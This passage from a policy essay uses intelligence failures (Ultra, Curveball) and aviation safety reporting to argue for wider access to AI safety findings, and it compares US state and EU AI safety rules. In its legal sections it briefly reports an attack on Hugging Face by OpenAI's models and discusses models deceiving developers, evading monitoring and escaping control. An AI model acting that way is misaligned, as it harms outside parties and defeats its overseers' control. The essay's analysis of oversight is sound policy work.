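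Bletchley Park sent the disguised texts to the Secret Intelligence Service in London, which issued them as agents' reports. According to Sale's *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park*, field commanders disregarded them because they didn't believe agents' reports and nobody had told them the true origin. Their scepticism about agents was reasonable, since a spy may misunderstand what he sees, exaggerate it or work for the other side. But the disguise led them to apply the same doubts to decrypts, which contained the enemy's own words and were far more reliable.

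The disguise could also hide corroboration. If three German headquarters mentioned the same attack, an officer who thought one spy had supplied all three reports would treat them as one man's opinion.

Sale, the first curator of the Bletchley Park museum, was writing long after the war, and a lecture published by King's College London (1992) explains the neglect differently. The speaker accepted that decrypts were plentiful during the Norwegian campaign and the last phase of the battle for France, but thought the British couldn't use them because they lacked expertise and secure procedures for sending them. If he was right, commanders could have done little more with the decrypts even if they had known the source. He also rejected claims that decrypts helped in the Battle of Britain, and dated the first potentially useful ones to January 1941.

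Historians still disagree about how valuable the decrypts were in 1940. Some books that dismiss them appeared before the archives released that year's decrypts, so their writers probably relied on the official history. If so, their agreement with it adds little evidence that it is right.

Britain later set up special liaison units, small teams of cipher and radio staff attached to major headquarters. Each unit received decrypts over its own secure link and showed them to a short list of officers who knew they were decrypts. The officers could not keep copies. Before acting on a decrypt, they needed a cover story, such as a reconnaissance flight that could plausibly have spotted the same target.

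Commanders used decrypts much more later in the war, but this doesn't prove that disguising the source had caused the earlier neglect. The units improved delivery as well as revealing the source, and the codebreakers had also become faster and more expert. The units do show that a service can tell selected readers where a report comes from without losing the secret, since German forces kept using Enigma until the end of the war.

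### One report counted three times

Hiding a source can also give a report too much weight, if readers mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret weapon, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the weapon exists as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 3). The odds rise to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

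Three independent reports of the same quality would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, making them 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. But if one source has repeated himself three times, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 25%.

An analyst who can't tell whether three matching reports come from one source or three independent ones should be surprisingly cautious. Suppose a source reports the weapon 60% of the time if it exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If one source always repeats himself, the chances of three matching reports are the same 60% and 20%. If three sources are independent, the chances that all of them report it fall to 21.6% (0.6³) and 0.8% (0.2³). If she thinks the two arrangements equally likely, the chances average 40.8% and 10.4%, so three matching reports are about 3.9 times as likely if the weapon exists.

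| What the analyst knows about three matching reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One source repeated himself | 3 | 25% |
| The sources are independent | 27 | 75% |
| Either is equally likely | About 3.9 | 30% |

If the sources really were independent, her ignorance of that one fact would cost the reports most of their weight.

American agencies made the opposite mistake before the Iraq war, according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The commission criticised the short daily briefs that agencies prepared for the president, because a steady run of items on the same subject looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from one source. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism*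 (2006) records that the White House let the commission read these briefs but refused to show them to senators.

The agencies also had three reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. All three were based on the same forged documents, one of which referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery as soon as it reviewed the documents. The CIA could have done so in October 2002, when they became available, but it took about six months to examine them, a delay that restricted access does little to explain.

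### The informant called Curveball

In October 2002, US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have them. They changed their judgement largely because an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories.

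A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and sent the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. It would not let the Americans question him, saying that he would refuse to talk to them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the agency circulated almost 100 of his reports without trying to establish whether he was truthful. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a conduit and that checking him was the analysts' job. The analysts had only the reports, so they could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed.

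Warnings about Curveball himself soon arrived. In May 2000, an American met him to test for medical evidence that he had been at a biological accident. The test was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, which the foreign service had said he couldn't speak. In 2001, that service described him as "out of control" and could not find him. A second foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that it believed much of his information but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

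The CIA's specialists in Iraqi biological weapons knew about these problems. The CIA did not share the operational messages with analysts at other agencies, who therefore endorsed a joint estimate without knowing how doubtful its main source was. State Department analysts dissented from the estimate's nuclear section, so they might have challenged the biological section too, although nothing shows that they would have. The Senate committee's 2004 report concluded that the CIA had abused its unique position in several significant instances, particularly in how it shared information.

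The CIA's specialists had the warnings and discounted them, so restricted access doesn't excuse their error. They also knew that satellite images showed a wall across the route supposedly used by the mobile laboratories Curveball described, but they speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to deceive the satellites. The commission thought that strong assumptions about Iraq were the main reason for the error, more than any failure to pass on doubts.

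### How one source came to look like several

The estimate cited multiple sources for its claims about the mobile laboratories. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator.

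The agency did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which wasn't always possible from the text. By July they were using the report again. In February 2003, a defence official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check a speech that Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, was about to give to the United Nations. The speech used information from the fabricator's report, but the official didn't recognise the source.

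The endorsements of Curveball were not independent either. A CIA memo of December 2002 stated that several foreign services had also judged him credible. But those services had reached that view together at a meeting in 2001, and at least one was relying on his reports. His influence also extended to judgments about chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about those weapons came from their confidence about biological ones.

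A lesser-known informant on chemical weapons shows the effect of compartments more clearly. In 2002 he also reported on Iraq's missiles, nuclear programme and biological weapons. That range should have made analysts suspicious, because Iraq kept these programmes so separate that one person was unlikely to know about all of them. But each working-level analyst saw only the reports on his or her own subject, so none of them realised how much the man claimed to know. They also didn't know that his information came from other, unidentified people. The specialists who defended Curveball had discounted warning signs about him, whereas these analysts never saw the ones about their informant.

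### Doubts that did not reach Powell

In autumn 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball and asked to meet the informant. The representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and warned that his service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The commission did not name the division chief, but Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, later said he was that person.

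One of Drumheller's senior officers argued against Curveball at a heated meeting on 19 December. A weapons analyst defended him because his reports were detailed and technically accurate. The assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, sided with the analyst, who he thought knew the case best. The officer said that she then took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who told her that analysts should make such judgements. Pavitt did not recall the meeting. The CIA needed both the operations officers' evidence about Curveball and the analysts' evidence about his story, but it let the analysts decide.

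Drumheller said that he warned McLaughlin in person before Powell's speech and mentioned the problem to George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin did not remember this warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin but couldn't tell how detailed they were. It noticed that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

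The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts. He had spent several days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech. According to the National Security Archive, he then held up a vial of powder at the United Nations and said that the same amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands. No secrecy rule required Tenet or McLaughlin to keep the doubts from him. Powell's ignorance seems to have resulted more from poor management than from a formal restriction.

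The doubts might not have changed the decision to invade, since Powell could have dropped the claim about the laboratories and made the rest of his case. The commission found no sign that political pressure had altered the agencies' analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this finding was too lenient on political leaders, noting that two CIA analysts had lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability. They seem to have lost them after the invasion, in which case their treatment can't explain the estimate, though it would have discouraged anyone else who had doubts.

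The CIA first questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. Investigators had already learned that his employer dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began, and that he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident he said he had witnessed. His family in Iraq was in danger, which gave the handling service a real reason to keep his name out of a speech, but a much weaker one to keep CIA interviewers away from him for four years.

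### What Naji Sabri told the CIA

In September 2002, the CIA received information that supposedly came from a senior Iraqi with direct access to Saddam Hussein, and prepared a highly restricted report on it for a few senior policymakers. NBC News later identified the man as Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, and two former intelligence officials confirmed this to Shane, a New York Times reporter. People who knew of the contact have given very different accounts of what he said.

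| Subject | Three Republican senators, describing the CIA's report | NBC News, citing intelligence sources | Drumheller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had none but was "aggressively and covertly" developing one | Saddam wanted one but needed much longer than the CIA thought | No active programme |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq was producing and stockpiling them | Iraq had some | No active programme |
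| Biological weapons | Scientists were dabbling, but there was no real programme | No active programme | No active programme |

Dawn's *Ex-Iraqi FM was on CIA payroll* (2006) and Democracy Now!'s *Ex-Iraq FM Acted as Paid CIA Informant* (2006) report NBC's version. Drumheller gave his version on American television in April 2006, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spook Spin*. The senators, Pat Roberts, Orrin Hatch and Saxby Chambliss, answered him in additional views attached to the 2006 Senate report. These views were theirs rather than the whole committee's findings, and their inquiry was unfinished. But they had seen the CIA's records of the case and wrote that no document supported him. Tenet also testified that Drumheller had mischaracterised the information.

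The first two accounts differ less than they appear to. According to the senators, Sabri said that Iraq would need 18 to 24 months to build a bomb once it had the nuclear material, while the CIA estimated several months to a year. Readers could take Sabri's statement as confirmation of an active programme or as evidence that the threat was less urgent. Drumheller's claim is harder to reconcile with the records, especially on chemical weapons. He had been right to distrust Curveball, and a colleague's emails support that part of his story, but no comparable document has emerged to support him on Sabri.

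The WMD Commission describes what appears to be the same report, without naming the official, and notes that the principal author of the October estimate received it despite the restriction. Most analysts did not. The most useful part for them would have been the description of an amateurish biological weapons effort, which contradicted Curveball. But the claim about chemical weapons would have pushed them further towards a false conclusion, so wider access might have improved one part of the estimate and made another worse.

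Tenet, who did see the information, said in 2004 that it had "solidified and reinforced" his view of the danger. Its secrecy may have made it more persuasive, as in Travers and colleagues' experiments, but it also largely agreed with what he already thought. Tenet had reason to be careful, because the information came through an intermediary. When CIA officers interviewed the official after the invasion, he denied saying that Iraq was making chemical weapons. He had obvious reasons to lie by then, and the CIA had not settled the question by March 2005.

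The CIA never circulated Sabri's statement that Iraq had no past, present or planned contact with al-Qaeda, even to the few people who received the rest of what he said. It told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the statement added nothing new. That is a poor reason for leaving it out if Sabri was independent of the earlier sources. The statement might still have deserved little weight, because an Iraqi minister would probably deny such contacts whether or not they existed. Policymakers could have taken that into account themselves if they had seen the statement.

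Drumheller said the White House had lost interest because "the policy was set", as Scheer quotes him in *Top Spy's Story on Prewar Intel Is Finally Told*. If he was right, officials saw the report and chose war anyway, and secrecy had little to do with that choice. But if the senators described the report correctly, much of it supported the case for war, and officials had no need to ignore it.

### What readers need to know about a source

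An intelligence service can share a source's track record with readers without naming him. If the fabricator had had a permanent code number, with any warnings attached to it, the people checking Powell's speech could have recognised his report. By 2005, the Defense Intelligence Agency had begun to reissue discredited reports with the warning attached, but US agencies still could not trace electronically which assessments relied on which source.

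Readers also need to know whether reports are independent. Replacing "multiple sources" with "about 100 reports from one man whom we have not been able to question, and one each from three others" would have put Curveball in no more danger. If a source is passing on what others told him, the report should say so, and say whether anyone knows who they are. Independence is harder to establish when a foreign service controls the source and won't reveal whether he also talks to its allies.

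Neither precaution helps much if the record is wrong, as it was for Curveball, whom the agencies officially rated as credible. Somebody with clearance has to be able to question the source, or at least his handlers, and to take doubts directly to the decision-maker. Drumheller's officer had the clearance and the doubts, but she failed to persuade the analysts and her own managers, which she had to do before Powell could hear from her.

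## Laws and proposals on who must see safety findings

General Motors was required to report a safety defect to the government within five working days. Since 2025, three US states have passed AI safety laws that follow a similar pattern. They set out in detail what developers must publish and report to officials, but contain much less about what the people who approve a release must read.

### Three state laws and a European code

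California acted first, passing SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

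All three laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which developers are covered, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only large frontier developer publicly known to meet California's definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

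The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it get an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours, as in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
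| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | EU law protects trade secrets |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff who work on critical risks, and lets them sue | Nothing in the act | Protects the same staff, but creates no right to sue | Treats non-retaliation as part of a healthy risk culture |
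| **What directors receive** | Anonymous staff warnings and the company's responses, every quarter | Nothing specified | The same as in California | Assurance about how the company manages risk |

All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

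When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. GM's staff kept the ignition switch out of the recall process for 20 months while they tried to explain the defect fully. Under the New York and Illinois wording, a company can't wait for a full explanation, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline. But none of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. If an engineer in a closed project learns of an incident and the compliance department does not, the company could argue about when it found out.

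### What the laws leave out

The red team's virus result, in the example of the release committee, would not be a reportable incident in any of the three states. They use almost the same definition, which covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
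- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

These laws therefore don't require the theft of a model's weights to be reported until someone is injured. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody, as far as is known, so it would probably have to be reported only if the models had deceived OpenAI.

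A different rule covers dangerous test results. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But a summary can omit a finding without redacting anything, as METR found with Anthropic's February report. The states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might cover the worst omissions, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

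Under the European code, a company that signs must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The AI Office can therefore examine the company's safety argument, whereas the state offices receive little about a released model beyond what the public sees.

### What reaches the board

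In California and Illinois, large AI developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the employee accuses. California's SB 53 contains the same requirements for this channel as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois version as an improvement.

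Directors are therefore entitled to see their staff's complaints but not the findings behind them. If all seven readers of the virus write-up assume that the committee has seen it, none of them will complain and the directors won't hear about it. A quarterly report can also arrive after the model has been released. None of the laws requires decision-makers to read the findings. The closest requirement is that a company describe, in a published safety framework, how it reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model. A company could meet that requirement with a paragraph written by a manager.

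Another clause could do more to get restricted findings to people outside the access list. It covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical incidents. Neither California nor Illinois lets a developer use a policy or contract to stop these employees from warning anyone with authority over them, or a colleague on the same kind of work who has the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A red-teamer who met this test could therefore take a restricted result to the chief executive, even if the chief executive was not on the access list. An engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the result would have to rely on more general laws.

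California also makes the protection easier to enforce. Once an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Illinois act has no such rule. It doesn't list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a fine, and it creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would probably have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act.

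The fines are small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations.

### Auditors who see more than the regulator

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

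Regulators don't get the same access. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and may still redact the report if they ask to see it. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought regulators might obtain one, but it gives regulators no right to one. Officials deciding whether to take a company to court may therefore have to trust an auditor the company chose, much as readers of METR's public assessment had to trust METR.

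The audit also covers compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and publication, rather than whether a model is safe. It could still expose discounting, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for those controls real power. The auditor could report, for example, that those staff learned of test results only after a release. The act doesn't require the company to show the report to its directors, although they could read the redacted version on its website.

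### Models that never leave the company

The state laws require a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which they define as making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to design its successor, without publishing anything about that model. This is a serious gap now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones.

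California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state office to agree to it. California and Illinois restrict the summaries to officials with "a specific need to know". New York uses the looser phrase "authorized to know".

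The government has thus created its own restricted set of findings, and it too risks overlooking what they show. An emergency office may have nobody who can tell whether a two-page summary of an AI model's ability to evade monitoring is alarming. California lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other agencies, but its list of what officials may share doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, while New York's list does.

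Lawmakers could go further by requiring developers to publish a short notice whenever they start using a new frontier model extensively inside the company. The notice could give the date, the main risks the company had tested for and whether an outsider had checked the results. Companies would be familiar with the idea, because the laws already require them to explain how they assess risks before "extensive" internal use. Rivals would learn that a new model existed, which would put the company at a commercial disadvantage, but it would not have to reveal how it built the model.

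### The federal testing framework

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

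The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which officials read the test results, or whether the company's own safety staff and directors receive them. If the government finds a dangerous ability and tells only the chief executive, access to that finding is restricted within the company too. Publishing a list of recipients by job title would answer the main questions without revealing anything about a model.

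### How aviation circulates a warning

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the space agency NASA. The system is meant to spread warnings without exposing the people who give them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them. NASA runs the system so that the FAA never handles the names, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

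The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes what happens to a report:

1. Experts screen it and immediately alert the organisations concerned if the danger is critical.
2. Analysts combine it with any other reports of the same event.
3. They remove details that could identify the reporter.
4. They label it by subject and add it to a public database, which goes back to 1988.

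British intelligence also hid its source in 1940, but it did so by attributing decrypted messages to an invented spy, so readers trusted them only as much as they trusted spies. A pilot who reads an aviation report knows what kind of person wrote it and can read the account itself. Combining the records also prevents the mistake American agencies made over Iraq, when they mistook several reports from one source for independent confirmation.

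AI developers could not copy all of this. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an expert could often guess which one a report described, whereas a report about one airport rarely identifies the crew because thousands of aircraft fly similar routes. Publishing a successful attack on an AI model may also help someone repeat it, while a report of a near miss does not help anyone cause a collision. A shared system for AI would probably need to limit reports to a closed group of readers, at least until developers had fixed the problem.

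### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. There had been warnings for years. In April 2024, a pilot told the reporting system that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his aircraft as he came in to land, and suggested better separation. His report was one of 33 in the public database about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport.

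Radar data showed how common such encounters were. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airlines and other commercial operators made 944,179 flights to or from the airport.

| How close an aeroplane and a helicopter came | Events | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390.1 |
| Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 |
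| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |

In many of the 15,214 events, the pilots may have seen each other and kept a safe distance, as the rules allowed. There was also no agreed definition of "too close". Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, recalls that the first estimates conflicted with later ones, so the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data. But even the 85 closest events in the last row amount to more than two a month.

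The organisations involved missed the danger for different reasons:

- **The airline could not see the most useful data.** PSA belonged to a data-sharing programme, but had no access to the two radar-based systems that measured how close aircraft came. The shared data it did receive took three to six months to arrive.
- **The Army hardly looked.** It didn't join the programme, ask the FAA for data or routinely use what the FAA made public. Its own near-miss system contained 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. Helicopter crews often didn't know they had set off an alarm in somebody else's cockpit.
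- **The FAA's air traffic branch had nearly everything.** One of its automated systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near collisions, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

One common measure of risk, the rate of collision alarms that order a pilot to climb or descend, did not cover the last moments of an approach, where the collision happened. The equipment suppresses these orders below 900 feet on the way down. The alarms were rarer near the airport than nationally, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7, and a manager who relied on them would have wrongly taken the lower rate as a sign of safety.

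The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data and limited use of it both kept organisations from identifying the danger. Limited use seems to have been the worse problem. The FAA had the most data and the power to move the helicopter route, and the NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's failure to review that data and act on recommendations. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving or removing the route after a near collision in 2013. Members of their group recalled that senior managers gave no explanation when nothing happened. The FAA also refused to mark dangerous places on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" were for aircraft on the ground.

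A helicopter at its maximum permitted height over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach to one of the runways. This problem could be seen without a database of near misses. After the collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to stop helicopters using that stretch while planes were using the runway, and within three days the FAA removed the stretch from its charts.

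Wider access helped in one case, when a helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alarms. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA tell everyone involved soon after such an event, and create a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of what counts as one.

Even though reporters' names were protected, some FAA employees feared retaliation and spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. A confidential form protects someone who describes an event, but it does less for a controller who argues in a meeting that her managers' route is dangerous.

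### Seven options inside a company

Developers can act without waiting for a law. The table compares seven arrangements that could stop an organisation from discounting a finding. A "cleared safety reader" is a member of the safety staff who can read every restricted finding relevant to a release and takes part in the release decision.

| Option | Problem it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
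| A minimum readership, such as Anthropic's 200 employees | Too few people can notice an omission and object | The most leak risk; little delay | Experiments support adding a few readers; no public example of 200 changing a decision |
| A cleared safety reader in every release decision | The finding never reaches the meeting, or nobody there can check it | One extra reader; delay if that person is away | Groups shared more when they knew who the expert was |
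| Tear-line summaries | The full finding is too sensitive to circulate | Some writing time; low leak risk | Mixed: Chernobyl's operators had a rule without its reason, and broke it |
| A direct line from the finding's author to the board | Managers soften or drop the warning | Directors' time; more false alarms | Criticism of Curveball grew milder as it moved up the CIA |
| Written reasons for overruling a finding | Decision-makers set it aside without weighing it | A few hours; records that a court might obtain | The NTSB's judgement about a log at the Washington tower |
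| A log of redactions | Readers don't know what is missing | It reveals that a secret exists, and may reduce trust | METR's table showed which conclusions rested on hidden evidence |
| Embedded external reviewers | Staff share the company's assumptions and interests | Another organisation that could leak; weeks of work | METR found that Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration; any effect on decisions is unknown |

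No one appears to have compared these options in a controlled trial inside a company, so the evidence comes from studies of students and intelligence officers, and from accident investigations.

The evidence for requiring written reasons is unusually direct. Until 2023, supervisors at the Washington tower had to log when and why they gave one controller both the helicopters and the aeroplanes. The tower then dropped the requirement, which the NTSB concluded made supervisors less likely to weigh the risk. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the collision. The NTSB's conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and nobody can know whether a log would have changed the arrangement that night. The NTSB still recommended such a log at every US tower.

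Written reasons would also make it much easier to tell discounting from informed disagreement. If OpenAI's executives had written down why they rejected the two employees' warning about monitoring, directors could have seen whether the executives had judged the danger to be small or had considered only the release date. GM adopted a version of this when it began requiring named people to approve closing a problem without action.

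Lawsuits are the main obstacle to honest records of safety decisions. An executive who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her reasons may write something bland, or keep the discussion out of writing, as some of GM's staff did. Lawmakers could follow aviation's example and prohibit regulators from basing a fine on an honest record of a safety decision. That would encourage candour, but it would also protect some companies that had recorded terrible reasons, so the protection should not cover anyone who hid a known danger.

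A cleared safety reader looks like the best first step because it adds so few people. The FAA's experience suggests that the reader's job must be to look for danger rather than check compliance, and that she needs the power to delay the decision until someone answers her. She should also see the findings before the committee settles on a launch date and becomes harder to persuade.

Tear-line summaries work best when such a reader can confirm that they are fair. In the virus example, a good summary would give the success rate and the number of attempts, and say who ran the test, whether anyone had repeated it and what kind of material was missing. The committee could then come close to the estimate that the full write-up supports.

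Reporting safety findings directly to the board is most useful when managers have a reason to stop a warning. It would do little if directors lacked the expertise to assess the findings or were already committed to the release. External reviewers can provide that expertise, but they take longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is too long for most release decisions, although reviewers already working inside the company could answer a narrower question in days.

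### The case for keeping access narrow

The security argument for restricting access is that a company can correct a bad decision but can't recall a leaked document. A red team's report may list attacks that work on a model millions of people are using, and anyone who steals the report can use those attacks until engineers fix the weaknesses.

Each reader is another person whom a spy could bribe, threaten or trick, and another account that a hacker could break into. Suppose that each reader has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 0.7% with seven readers and about 18% with 200 (1 − 0.999^200). The risk per reader could be much higher if a state intelligence service targets the company. Screening readers wouldn't remove the risk, because even a careful and loyal employee can open a malicious attachment.

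Leaks can also make a company reluctant to produce findings, as Meta's experience after 2021 suggests. Confidentiality can encourage reporting, since aviation's reporting systems depend on pilots' trust that their names will stay secret. California's legislature accepted a version of this argument when it exempted incident reports from public-records requests, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Washington collision also supports narrow access, because the FAA had the data and still missed the danger. A company that widens access may therefore increase the risk of a leak and gain nothing.

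These are strong reasons against sending a complete attack report to 200 people, but much weaker ones against giving it to one more. Under the same assumption, an eighth reader raises the yearly risk of a leak by about 0.1 percentage points. If that reader attends the release meeting and has a 30% chance of raising a finding that nobody else there knows about, a leak would have to be about 300 times as harmful as missing the finding to justify withholding the report from her. In the virus example the two harms are similar, because releasing the model would give the public much the same help as leaking the write-up.

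Some releases are also irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for letting someone involved in it read the whole finding first.

Companies can reduce the remaining risk by controlling how people read findings instead of who may know them. The special liaison units of the Second World War let commanders read decrypts but not keep them, and the Illinois law lets developers impose similar conditions on auditors. A reading room is slow and inconvenient, and it can't stop someone from remembering a short recipe. But it does protect against the theft of a long report from a laptop, which is probably a likelier leak for most findings.

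Confidential sources need anonymity, which does not require restricting what they report. Pilots who report near misses want their names kept secret, but most have no reason to hide the near miss itself. If red-teamers at an AI company worry about their careers, the company can remove their names from a report and leave the evidence in. Restricting the evidence as well gives them no further protection and makes it harder for a colleague to confirm their findings.
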